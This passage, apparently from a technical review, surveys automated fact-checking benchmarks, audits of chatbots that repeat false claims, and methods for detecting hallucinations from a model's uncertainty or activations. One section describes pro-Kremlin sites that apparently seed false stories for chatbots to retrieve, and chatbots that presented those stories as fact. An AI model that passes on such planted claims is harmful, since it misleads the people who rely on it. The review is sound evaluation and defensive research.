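In most of these systems, language models now write the search questions, read the evidence and choose the verdict. The systems can check far more claims than a newsroom can. The 2025 winner took 54 seconds per claim, or about 1,600 claims a day on one processor. The models also read many languages. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, described conspiracy theories that had been debunked only in Turkish. A chatbot found the debunkings and summarised them for him.

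A model's knowledge stops when its training data ends. A model whose data ended in early 2018 could confirm Griffith's claim from memory, but its data would not include the rise that followed. It is also hard to tell whether a correct verdict came from memory or from the evidence. The winning team in Cao and colleagues' competition used Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training data ended in January 2025. Only 22 of the 352 test claims appeared after that date. The team scored 73% on these and 53% on the older claims. Cao and colleagues suggest that evidence on recent events is easier to find, but 22 claims are too few to confirm this.

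With web search, the verdict depends on what the search returns. Akhtar and colleagues compared ways of searching for evidence on 20 claims:

| Search terms | Claims with complete evidence |
|---|---|
| The claim itself | 6 of 20 |
| Questions written by a program | 9 of 20 |
| Questions written by annotators | 16 of 20 |
| All the organisers' queries, including some based on the annotators' answers | 19 of 20 |

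The organisers used the last method to build the document collections for the competitions, then added any missing reference evidence. A newsroom has no such collection for a new claim, so the scores probably overstate how well the programs would do there. The collections may not give a large advantage, however, since a team that used Google instead came fifth of 21 in 2024, with a score of 48%.

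New claims are even harder to check. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. He and other researchers also found that published fact-checks can greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data, but a model has no such help with a claim that nobody has checked. AVeriTeC cannot fully measure this problem because all its claims come from published fact-checks, so a journalist has already found enough material to write about each one.

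### Claims that mislead without being false

Griffith's claim can be defended as literally true. If total emissions had risen by 3.4% in 2018, as carbon dioxide emissions did, they would still have been about 9% below the 2007 level. The annotators' verdict makes sense only if listeners would conclude that emissions were still falling. Checking such a claim means judging whether the figures are right, what the speaker left out, and what the audience will infer.

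Programs do badly on claims labelled as cherry-picking or as having not enough evidence. In 2025, none scored above 0.1 on either group. Only about 17 of that year's claims (1.7%) were labelled as cherry-picking, so each program's score on them is imprecise, but the 2024 results were also poor. When human raters considered a program's evidence conflicting or cherry-picked, the program's verdict was "refuted" in 54% of cases and agreed with the raters in only 36%. Without a human check, such a program would often call a selective but accurate statement false.

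The overall score gives designers little reason to improve results on the two rare verdicts, "not enough evidence" and "cherry-picking". One team in 2024 barred its program from using either, because its model chose them too often, and still came fifth. A tester who cares about misleading claims can average the scores for all four verdicts with equal weight. The 2024 winner scored 0.64 on supported claims, 0.73 on refuted ones, 0.12 on those with not enough evidence and 0.19 on cherry-picking. Its average was 0.42, while its overall score was 0.63.

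### Audits of chatbots that repeat false claims

An auditor can start with claims already known to be false and count how often chatbots repeat them, rather than asking a program to find out whether a claim is true. The best-known audits come from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), NewsGuard takes its prompts from its own catalogue of provably false claims.

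NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of responses in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* notes that, over the same year, the chatbots gained web search and the share of refusals fell from 31% to zero. The last two rows of this table are calculated from those figures, assuming that all remaining responses rejected the false claim.

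| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim, among all responses | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Rejected the false claim | 51% | 65% |
| Repeated the false claim, among answers given | 26% | 35% |

The chatbots spread more falsehoods, but they also corrected more. The rate of false claims roughly doubled across all prompts, but rose by about a third among the prompts the chatbots answered. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) counts refusals as failures in a NewsGuard audit of seven languages, and reports failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese. Counting refusals the same way would raise the August 2024 figure from 18% to 49%.

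Rates for individual chatbots in August 2025 ranged from 10% for Claude and 17% for Gemini to 57% for Inflection's Pi. The published percentages are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that each chatbot was given 30 prompts. If so, the results for Claude and Gemini differed by only two answers.

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reports an overall rate of more than 28% for 11 chatbots on 10 false claims. The drop from 35% could reflect better chatbots, easier claims, or the addition of DeepSeek. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026) tests the same 11 chatbots, again on 10 false claims, but readers have to request the report containing the results.

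NPR and NewsGuard published more of their method for a joint test in July 2026. They took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or by groups aligned with them, and wrote two questions about each. One was neutral ("did this happen?") and the other assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). They asked six chatbots with web access all 30 questions. A response counted as a successful debunking only if it challenged the story at the start, included an accurate analysis of it and reached the right conclusion. A mixed response counted as a failure. In one mixed response, Meta AI repeated a fabricated story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France and did not mention the lack of official confirmation until the sixth paragraph.

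The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. NPR also compared them with search engines, this time counting a response as a failure only if it did not challenge the story at all. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often. This comparison favored the search engines, because a page with one good link passed even if a user might never click on it.

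Google objected that such questions are "rare" and that many of the failed responses offered useful context and links. The first objection is fair if someone reads the result as the share of all chatbot answers that are false, because these questions, like SimpleQA's, are not a sample of ordinary use. The second objection is about the scoring rule, and testers can address it by reporting mixed responses separately.

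### Sites that may be written for chatbots

Some publishers may be trying to feed false claims directly to chatbots. In a 2024 audit, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 19 false stories from a network of fake American news sites linked to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida sheriff's deputy living in Moscow. NewsGuard asked about a story in some prompts and requested an article promoting it in others. According to Futurism's *Top Chatbots are Parroting Russian Propaganda, Report Finds*, the chatbots repeated the stories in about a third of 570 responses and in many cases cited Dougan's sites.

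The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin sites based in Moscow, published about 3.6 million items in 2024, according to Mezha's *ChatGPT, Meta AI та інші чат-боти брешуть вдвічі частіше*, a Ukrainian news report. In August 2025, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots whether the leader of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. He had not, but six repeated the claim, which The Decoder traces to the network. Blocking the sites may not be enough. Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting them directly in March 2025, but then cited the network's posts on the Russian social media platform VK.

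These results show that chatbots can find planted stories and present them as fact, but not that the stories entered the models' training data, since a chatbot with web search may have retrieved them when answering. The publishers' intentions are also uncertain. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project inferred that the Pravda sites target algorithms from how awkward they are for people to use, but the sites could be badly made for other reasons.

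It is also unclear whether chatbots are especially vulnerable. In the 2026 test, NPR found that, in most cases, AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search engines listed them. Claude's failed answers cited such sources more often than its successful ones. The sources may have misled the model, or Claude may have both failed and cited poor sources on topics that reliable media had not covered. To separate these explanations, a tester could ask the same questions with search off, with search on, and with search on but the suspect sites blocked. If the false answers appeared only when search was on and the sites were not blocked, the sites would be the likely cause.

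### What fact-checkers automate

Fact-checking organisations mostly use these tools to find claims rather than to judge them. The UK charity Full Fact builds its own system. According to a newsletter of the International Fact-Checking Network, the system reads headlines, transcribes broadcasts and scans social media, then flags the claims most likely to mislead or cause harm. Full Fact has offered it to American newsrooms for the 2026 midterm elections.

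A version of BERT, an early language model, labels each sentence by type and removes those that fact-checkers rarely need, such as predictions. This reduces hundreds of thousands of items to tens of thousands, which fact-checkers can filter by topic. Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* explains that they can also search the claims by speaker or party. When they find a misleading and potentially harmful claim, they research it, then write and publish an article. Another program then compares new media reports with recently checked claims and alerts the fact-checkers when someone repeats one.

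With this division of work, a fact-checker can dismiss a false alarm in a few seconds, but nobody may ever see a claim that the filter wrongly removes. High recall therefore matters more than high precision for the first filter. Removing predictions is also risky, because a prediction can contain a factual claim. For example, "Emissions will keep falling" implies that emissions are falling now.

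## Detecting likely errors from the model's own uncertainty

Checking a claim against evidence takes time, and sometimes no evidence can be found. Likely errors can also be detected by looking for signs that the model was uncertain. A model that has learned a fact well should repeat it each time it is asked and assign it a high probability, while its answers about a fact it has not learned tend to vary. Some detectors need only the model's text. Others need the probabilities it assigns to tokens, or its activations, which are the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Users of closed models can usually see the text and sometimes the probabilities, but not the activations.

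### Asking the same question several times

In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) compare a model's answer with 20 others it gives to the same prompt. They generate the others at a higher temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. For each sentence in the original answer, they ask a language model whether each of the 20 others supports it. They count "yes" as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, then average these values to get the sentence's score.

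Suppose a model writes that Ilse Marton, the invented chemist, was born in 1911. If 5 of 20 further biographies give 1911 and 15 give other years, the sentence scores 0.75, which makes it suspect. A true sentence can also score high if the other biographies omit that detail.

SelfCheckGPT was tested on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, mostly about people. Annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences and found something false in about 73% of them. SelfCheckGPT's area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, was 93.4%, compared with 87.5% for the best method based on GPT-3's token probabilities. A random detector would score 73.0%, the share of false sentences.

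The score is high in large part because so many of the sentences were false. In a harder test, the detector had to find entirely invented sentences in passages that were not entirely invented. It scored 53.2%, compared with 29.7% for a random detector.

A small entailment classifier that looks for contradictions did almost as well as the language model on the main test, at 92.5%, and takes less compute to run. Using 4 samples instead of 20 lowered the correlation with human ratings of whole passages only from 0.78 to 0.76. Replacing the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article raised the correlation to 0.86, so checking against evidence still works better where evidence exists. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) applies the same idea to single facts instead of sentences, which makes it easier to correct the errors it finds.

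### Asking the model for its confidence

Asking the model how sure it is takes less computation. Its stated confidence can be used to detect errors if it gives lower figures for wrong answers than for right ones. This property is different from calibration. A model that states 95% for every right answer and 90% for every wrong one is badly overconfident about its errors, but its AUROC is 1.

A variant called P(True) asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability it assigns to "True" as the score. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested it on Mistral 7B and found an AUROC of 0.66 on trivia questions, but 0.48 on maths problems and 0.45 on a test of gender stereotypes, both no better than chance. Farquhar and colleagues found that P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so results from small models may understate how well it works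 on the largest current ones.

### Token probabilities

If a developer can see the token probabilities, the model's uncertainty is available without any further requests. A model that lacks a fact, such as a person's birthday, spreads its probability over many possible answers, so the one it writes tends to have a low probability. Manakul and colleagues tested two simple scores for a sentence, where p is the probability of each token:

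average score = mean of −ln p over all tokens

maximum score = −ln p for the least likely token

Suppose a sentence has ten tokens. Nine have a probability of 0.9, and the tenth, a birth year, has a probability of 0.1. The average negative log-probability is 0.33, about the same as if every token had a probability of 0.72, so the average hides the doubtful year. The maximum is 2.30 and comes from the year, but in other sentences it can come from an unusual word that has nothing to do with the facts.

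Orgad and colleagues reduced this problem by looking only at the tokens that decide whether the answer is right, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". For Mistral 7B on trivia questions, this raised the AUROC of the least-likely-token method from 0.63 to 0.75. They used a language model to find the deciding tokens, which takes extra computation.

When a closed model doesn't reveal its probabilities, a tester can run its text through an open model and use that model's probabilities instead. SelfCheckGPT reports poor results from this approach with LLaMA 30B. Scoring by average token probability reached 75.4% on the main test, barely above the 73.0% expected by chance. A measure of how widely LLaMA spread its probability over possible next tokens did better, at 80.8%. The paper suggests that models have different styles, so one model may assign low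 probability to another's ordinary wording.

### Semantic entropy

A model can be certain of a fact and still uncertain how to phrase it. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are different strings of tokens, so a measure based on wording treats them as disagreement. Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, measures disagreement in meaning. It has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times.
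2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to judge this.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, where p is the probability of each group:

semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln p

If the token probabilities are available, they determine p. Otherwise p is the group's share of the ten answers. This text-only version performed about as well.

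Suppose the model answers the question about sotorasib's target ten times, giving KRAS G12C seven times, G12D twice and G12V once. The entropy is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303, or about 0.80 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if they all differed.

The entropy would also be 0.80 if seven answers gave the wrong variant and two gave the right one. The score measures how uncertain the model is about a question, so it can't be used to identify which answer is correct.

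The study used five sets of questions: trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school arithmetic problems. Six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families answered 400 test questions from each set without any source text. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting wrong answers.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with sampled answers and solved examples in the prompt | 0.698 |
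| Entropy based on wording | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's activations | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size. The classifier had only 400 training questions per set, which may partly explain its low score.

For longer text, Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the researchers computed the entropy of these answers together with the original claim. This method detected errors better overall than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was true.

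The grouping step can wrongly separate compatible answers. A model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and its answers varied between 1998 and 1 October 1998. The program put these in separate groups and reported uncertainty.

### Training a probe on activations

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token by a long list of numbers, the token's activation at that layer. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from these numbers, in this case whether a statement is true. A tester trains one as follows:

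1. Collect statements or model answers and label each one true or false.
2. Run each through the model and save the activation of one token at one layer.
3. Fit a classifier that predicts the label from the activation.
4. Repeat for several layers, keep the best, and test it on examples that played no part in the training.

The simplest probe is linear. Without changing the language model, it multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability.

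Azaria and Mitchell introduced SAPLMA, a small neural network probe with three hidden layers, in 2023. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they trained it on true and false statements about five topics, tested it on a sixth, and compared five of the 32 layers in each of two models. *Truth is Universal* (2024) reports that SAPLMA was highly accurate but that its training statements were all affirmative. The models were also given the statements, so the result does not show how well a probe detects errors in a model's own answers.

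Orgad and colleagues trained probes on models' own answers, which they labelled by comparing them with reference answers. They found that how well a probe detects errors depends heavily on which token it reads. The table gives AUROCs for Mistral 7B.

| Method | Trivia | Gender stereotypes | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest probability among the deciding tokens | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Probe on the last token of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
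| Probe on the last token of the answer | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe on the last deciding token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The probe on the last token of the question runs before the model has written anything, so it can only estimate how likely the model is to answer correctly.

The researchers also had the model answer each question 30 times and used a probe to pick the best answer. For some kinds of question, accuracy was 30 to 40 percentage points higher than with the usual methods of choosing an answer. The activations evidently contain information about the right answer that the model's output does not reflect. But the probe learned how to use that information by training on labelled answers, so the result does not mean that the model could have used it unaided.

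### Probes for long answers

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes that score every token as the model writes. They focused on names, dates, citations and similar details because these have clear boundaries in the text. Claude Sonnet 4 searched the web for each detail in thousands of long answers and labelled it as supported or not. Details with too little evidence counted as hallucinated. A detail's score is the highest among its tokens because only some of them may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002".

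The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. The second kind of probe adds LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to the language model and trained with the probe.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers (LongFact) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Trivia | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Maths | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

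An AUROC of 0.90 still leaves many false alarms. In LongFact answers, the best probe found 72% of hallucinated details at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of correct ones. If 100 of 1,000 details were hallucinated, it would catch 72 and wrongly flag 90, for a precision of 44%. Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the model and replacing its answer with "I don't know" whenever a score was too high. To reduce hallucinations meaningfully, they had to give up about half of the correct answers, and they consider the method not ready for practical use.

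The accuracy of the labels limits both training and measurement. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 sampled details. When the researchers inserted 904 errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labelling program found 80.6% of them but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. Probes of this kind can also miss a false connection between two real things, such as a real scientist credited with another's discovery.

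*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that linear probes miss more complex patterns in the activations. It replaces the linear probe with a small neural network and reports better detection.

### Reading a closed model's text through an open model

Outsiders can't examine a closed model's activations, but they can feed its answers to an open-weight model and examine the activations there. Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) do this in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* for answers based on a source document. The open model processes the document, the question and the answer. A program then computes 18 kinds of measurement, including how strongly the model draws on the document while processing the answer. A classifier uses these measurements to judge whether the document supports the answer.

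The researchers collected 72,135 examples from five datasets and used 70% of them to train a general classifier. They compared seven reader models with 0.5 billion to 9 billion parameters. On RAGTruth, the best AUROC for each reader ranged only from 0.814 to 0.837. An earlier method, which examines the activations of the model that wrote the answer, scored 0.733.

The narrow spread suggests that a small reader is enough, but it comes from a specialised classifier trained on only 10,563 RAGTruth examples. The general classifier scored between 0.798 and 0.816. Some of the measurements, such as the score from Vectara's HHEM classifier and the word overlap between answer and document, also barely depend on the reader. In one part of the classifier, measurements of the reader's attention account for over 88% of the importance, so HHEM probably doesn't explain most of the result. A comparison without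 HHEM would settle the question.

The classifiers did worse on a collection that played no part in training. They averaged 67% to 70% accuracy across supported and unsupported claims, while MiniCheck, a small entailment classifier, reached 75%. Singh and colleagues attribute the gap to document length, since they cut training documents to 1,200 characters and the new ones averaged about 3,000. Their near-perfect results on HaluEval (AUROC above 0.99) mean little, because Namjoo and colleagues reached 0.973 there using only the wording of the answers.

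This method tests faithfulness and needs a source document. The best evidence on checking factuality without one comes from Obeso and colleagues, who used probes on one open model to check answers written by another. The AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when a model's probe checked that model's own answers. However, every probe did worse on the answers of larger models, perhaps because the model reading them lacked the knowledge to recognise the correct ones. A small open model may therefore be a poor checker for a much larger closed one.

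### Errors that a model repeats consistently

Suppose many of the texts a model trained on give 1911 as Ilse Marton's birth year, although she was born in 1913. The model's 20 further biographies then all give 1911, and SelfCheckGPT gives the sentence a score of 0. The semantic entropy is also 0, the token probabilities are high, and the model reports high confidence. Every method based on uncertainty scores the error as it would a well-known fact. Common misconceptions are likely to produce the same result, and Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy does not address them.

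The share of errors that come from wrong knowledge depends on the questions. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) sorted errors into four kinds by separately testing what a model knew and asking it the same question repeatedly. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, they attributed 47.6% of errors to wrong knowledge and 37.4% to missing knowledge. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they attributed only 7.2% to wrong knowledge. These figures are rough because the tests used to classify errors differ between datasets.

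Probes are trained on answers labelled as true or false, which may help them detect errors. On TriviaQA, Tong and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.840 for the probe SAPLMA, compared with 0.747 for SelfCheckGPT and 0.708 for semantic entropy. These figures cover all errors together, but probes detect some kinds of error much better than others. When Orgad and colleagues trained probes to recognise different kinds of error, the AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions on which a model gave many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which it mostly repeated the same wrong answer. One possible reason is that a false fact the model has learned thoroughly produces activations much like those of a true one.

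Neither study measures how well a probe separates consistent errors from consistent correct answers. A tester could measure this by computing the probe's AUROC on only the questions that a model answers identically every time.

Some consistent errors occur even though the model has learned the right fact. In an example from Tong and colleagues, a model must choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. The question mentions Warner Bros. Records, which fits both, and specifies a musician not associated with the All-Stars, which rules out Clapton. The model still chose Clapton, possibly because it associates him more strongly with the record label. Their detector removes the most influential phrase and measures how the model's preference changes. The detector achieved an AUROC of 0.949 on TriviaQA, but it needs a second candidate answer for comparison and cannot be expected to help when the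 model never learned the right fact. Comparing the claim with outside evidence is the most direct check for that kind of error.

### How well probes transfer to new subjects

A probe may learn patterns that are specific to its training questions. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most did better than chance, but they rarely beat a score based on token probabilities, which needs no training. The exceptions were mostly pairs of datasets that require similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. When Tong and colleagues trained SAPLMA on questions about scientists, its AUROC was 0.657 on that dataset and 0.612 on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings.

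*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested SAPLMA on the same statements in altered forms and concluded that models' representations of truth rely on superficial resemblance.

Obeso and colleagues had better results with a linear probe that did as well on medical answers as on the general ones it had trained on, and also worked on maths. They used about 25,000 training examples on many subjects, which may explain the better results. Probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, while those trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 on short ones.

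Very high scores deserve suspicion. *MultiHaluDet* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) reports an AUROC of up to 0.986 in English for a probe that uses many layers, and good results on French, Bengali and Amharic translations. But the correct answers in its trivia set are the dataset's reference answers, while a small language model wrote the wrong ones. The probe may have learned to distinguish the two sources' writing styles, and translation would not necessarily remove the difference.

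### What each method costs to run

| Method | Access needed | Extra work for each answer | Labelled training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | One short request | None |
| SelfCheckGPT | Text | 20 more answers and 20 checks per sentence | None |
| Token probabilities | Probabilities | Almost none | None |
| Semantic entropy | Text | 10 more answers and 18 to 90 comparisons | None |
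| Linear probe | Activations | Almost none | Thousands of examples |
| Proxy analyser | Text and a source document | One pass through a small open model, plus HHEM | Thousands of examples |

An eight-sentence passage in the SelfCheckGPT study requires 160 checks, 20 for each sentence. For semantic entropy, the number of comparisons depends on how much the answers differ. A program compares each new answer with one member of each existing group, in both directions, which takes 18 comparisons if all ten answers agree and up to 90 if they all differ. A service that gives 100,000 short answers a day would need to generate a million more each day to compute semantic entropy for all of them.

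Most of the work in using a probe comes during training, when someone has to label the examples. Labelling long answers through web searches is expensive, but Obeso and colleagues found that a probe for one model can be trained on another model's labelled answers, and they have published their data for reuse. Adding LoRA improves detection but can change the model's output. With a penalty for such changes, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B kept an AUROC of 0.89 while the output stayed almost the same.

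Semantic entropy probes use a single set of activations to predict how much a model's answers would vary. They take less computation than semantic entropy because they require repeated sampling only during training, and they need no labels of true and false. They are somewhat less accurate, however, and because they are trained to predict disagreement among answers, they are also likely to miss errors that the model repeats every time.

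## Testing the detectors and the automated judges

To validate a detector, a tester collects outputs from a language model, labels each one true or false without using the detector, and measures how well the detector's scores separate the two groups. The result depends on where the false outputs came from, who labelled them, which part of the text counts as the error, and how common errors are. Reported scores often don't hold when a detector is used in a product, because the errors there differ in kind and frequency from those in the test.

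### False answers written for the test

Finding a model's natural mistakes takes a lot of human labour, so some test builders create the mistakes themselves. Belikova and Rykov call these errors synthetic, and call errors semi-natural if a tester provokes the model into making them, for instance by withholding a text it needs to answer the question. Synthetic errors take less labour to produce and are easy to balance by type, but a detector can learn to recognise how they were written instead of whether they are false.

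Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, compared how well text classifiers detect artificial and natural errors. A classifier trained on HaluEval, whose false answers ChatGPT wrote on request, reached an F1 of 99.6%. Classifiers trained in the same way reached only 66% to 69% on two collections of natural errors, RAGTruth and the researchers' own TRIVIA+. Marking every answer as hallucinated would give an F1 of 67% on HaluEval, where half the answers are false, and 52% on TRIVIA+, where 35% are false.

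TRIVIA+ is an attempt to meet seven conditions that Chen and colleagues set for a good test of detectors:

- natural errors
- labels checked by people
- long source documents
- training labels with realistic mistakes
- both contradictions of the source and unsupported additions
- answers from several models
- several subject areas

None of the 23 earlier collections the researchers reviewed met all seven. But TRIVIA+ has its own bias. To find enough errors, the researchers chose questions on which the largest of their three models had given an answer that shared few words with the reference. This skews the mix of questions, though the answers themselves are natural.

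### PARALLAX and the answer in the prompt

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, found that detectors that read a model's activations are also vulnerable to this problem, even though they do not judge the wording directly. They compared 22 detection methods on six datasets, using Llama 3.3 70B as the main model, and ran four of the methods on 11 other models.

In four of the datasets, the tester puts prewritten correct and false answers into the text the model reads, rather than having the model write its own, and records the model's activations. Activations represent whatever the model is reading, including the length and style of an answer. A probe can therefore separate correct answers from false ones by their wording, even if the model has no information about which are true.

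To measure this effect, Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a control that uses no language model. It compares the words of the false answer with those of the reference answer, giving more weight to rare words. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a set of legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. The control can't be used as a detector, because in real use there is no reference answer. But it shows that a method could recover nearly all of the label from wording alone on HaluEval, and much less on MedHallu and TruthfulQA.

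The researchers also tested the effect directly with DRIFT, their own probe, which measures how activations change between four of the model's upper layers. DRIFT had an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval's ready-made answers, but 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to the questions.

The other two datasets, HaluBench and RAGTruth, contain freely written answers that someone labelled afterwards. The table shows AUROCs for some of the methods.

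| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-similarity control | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| HaMI (probe using several sampled answers) | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| Variance of activations across ten answers | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| P(True) | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
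| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that most established methods perform near chance once the artefact is gone, and that only SAPLMA and DRIFT, both trained on labelled answers, consistently do better. SAPLMA and DRIFT each averaged 0.88 on HaluBench across all 12 models, compared with 0.56 for SelfCheckGPT.

The warning about ready-made answers is well supported, but the conclusion about the methods is too strong. HaMI and the variance method also did well on HaluBench. The paper reports that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but its table shows scores from 0.39 to 0.78. HaluBench also has wording cues, since the control scored 0.77 there. Some results differ between parts of the paper. For example, DRIFT's AUROC on MedHallu is 0.55 in the main table and 0.89 in an appendix.

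Even the successful probes did not transfer well to other datasets. In a separate experiment, DRIFT trained on HaluBench scored 0.80 on HaluBench, 0.60 on TruthfulQA and 0.52 on RAGTruth.

### Labels based on word overlap

Many researchers label natural answers using ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference in the same order. The score is the harmonic mean (F1) of the shared words as a proportion of the answer and as a proportion of the reference. Researchers commonly label an answer as hallucinated if it scores below 0.3.

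Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris." One of the answer's six words matches, so precision is 1/6, recall is 1 and the score is 0.29. The test counts this correct answer as a hallucination. If the reference is "KRAS G12C" and the model answers "KRAS G12D", half the words match, so the score is 0.5 and the test counts a wrong answer as correct.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) checked these labels against human judgment. Three people judged 200 answers by Mistral 7B, a sample balanced to include cases where ROUGE and an LLM judge disagreed. The published rates imply that people found 70 of the answers wrong and 130 correct. ROUGE labelled 67 of the wrong answers as hallucinated, but also 100 of the correct ones.

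The team then scored the same detectors twice, first against ROUGE labels and then against labels from an LLM judge, GPT-4o mini. These are the AUROCs for Mistral on real Google searches:

| Detector | ROUGE labels | Judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank (how varied the activations are) | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore (how much activations differ between answers) | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity (average token probability) | 0.852 | 0.584 |
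| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Semantic entropy has the lowest score of the four under ROUGE labels and the highest under the judge's labels. The paper reports a 45.9% drop for perplexity, calculated by dividing the difference by the lower score. The drop is 31% of the original score. The drops were generally smaller for Llama 3.1 8B, and some of its scores rose.

Length explains much of the inflation. ROUGE gives long answers low scores even when they are correct, so a detector that mostly responds to length appears to detect hallucinations. EigenScore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. When the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers four times, without changing the facts, AUROC against ROUGE labels rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

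Length is also somewhat useful for detecting wrong answers, which tended to be longer even by the judge's labels. With five example answers in the prompt, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. A paper on a new detector should therefore report how well length alone does on the same answers.

### Sixteen detectors under one protocol

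Researchers also tend to test new detectors on different models, prompts and datasets, so the scores are hard to compare. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 detectors on the same answers from four open models (two Llama and two Qwen). The 17 datasets include trivia, summaries, maths, code and software tool use. GPT-4o mini labelled every answer, and the researchers left out abstentions.

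The averages in this table are calculated from the published results, giving each dataset and model equal weight. The last column gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the four models.

| Detector | Average AUROC | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.70–0.78 |
| MIND (probe that needs no labels of true and false) | 0.75 | 0.63–0.84 |
| PRISM (probe, unrelated to the benchmark of that name) | 0.72 | 0.60–0.80 |
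| P(True) | 0.70 | 0.54–0.73 |
| Perplexity | 0.68 | 0.62–0.74 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.68 | 0.51–0.74 |
| SelfCheckGPT with an entailment classifier | 0.66 | 0.61–0.71 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.60–0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.60 | 0.51–0.61 |
| CCS (looks for a consistent direction in activations) | 0.59 | 0.54–0.57 |

The top three detectors are probes that use the model's activations, but using activations doesn't guarantee a good result, since CCS uses them too and ranks last. On the smallest Llama model, detectors that use token probabilities averaged 0.665, compared with 0.661 for those that use only text and 0.659 for those that use activations. The ranking favours trained probes, because Li and colleagues trained each one on 60% of a dataset and tested it on another part of the same dataset. A company that applies a probe to a new kind of question should expect it to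 perform worse than it did in these tests.

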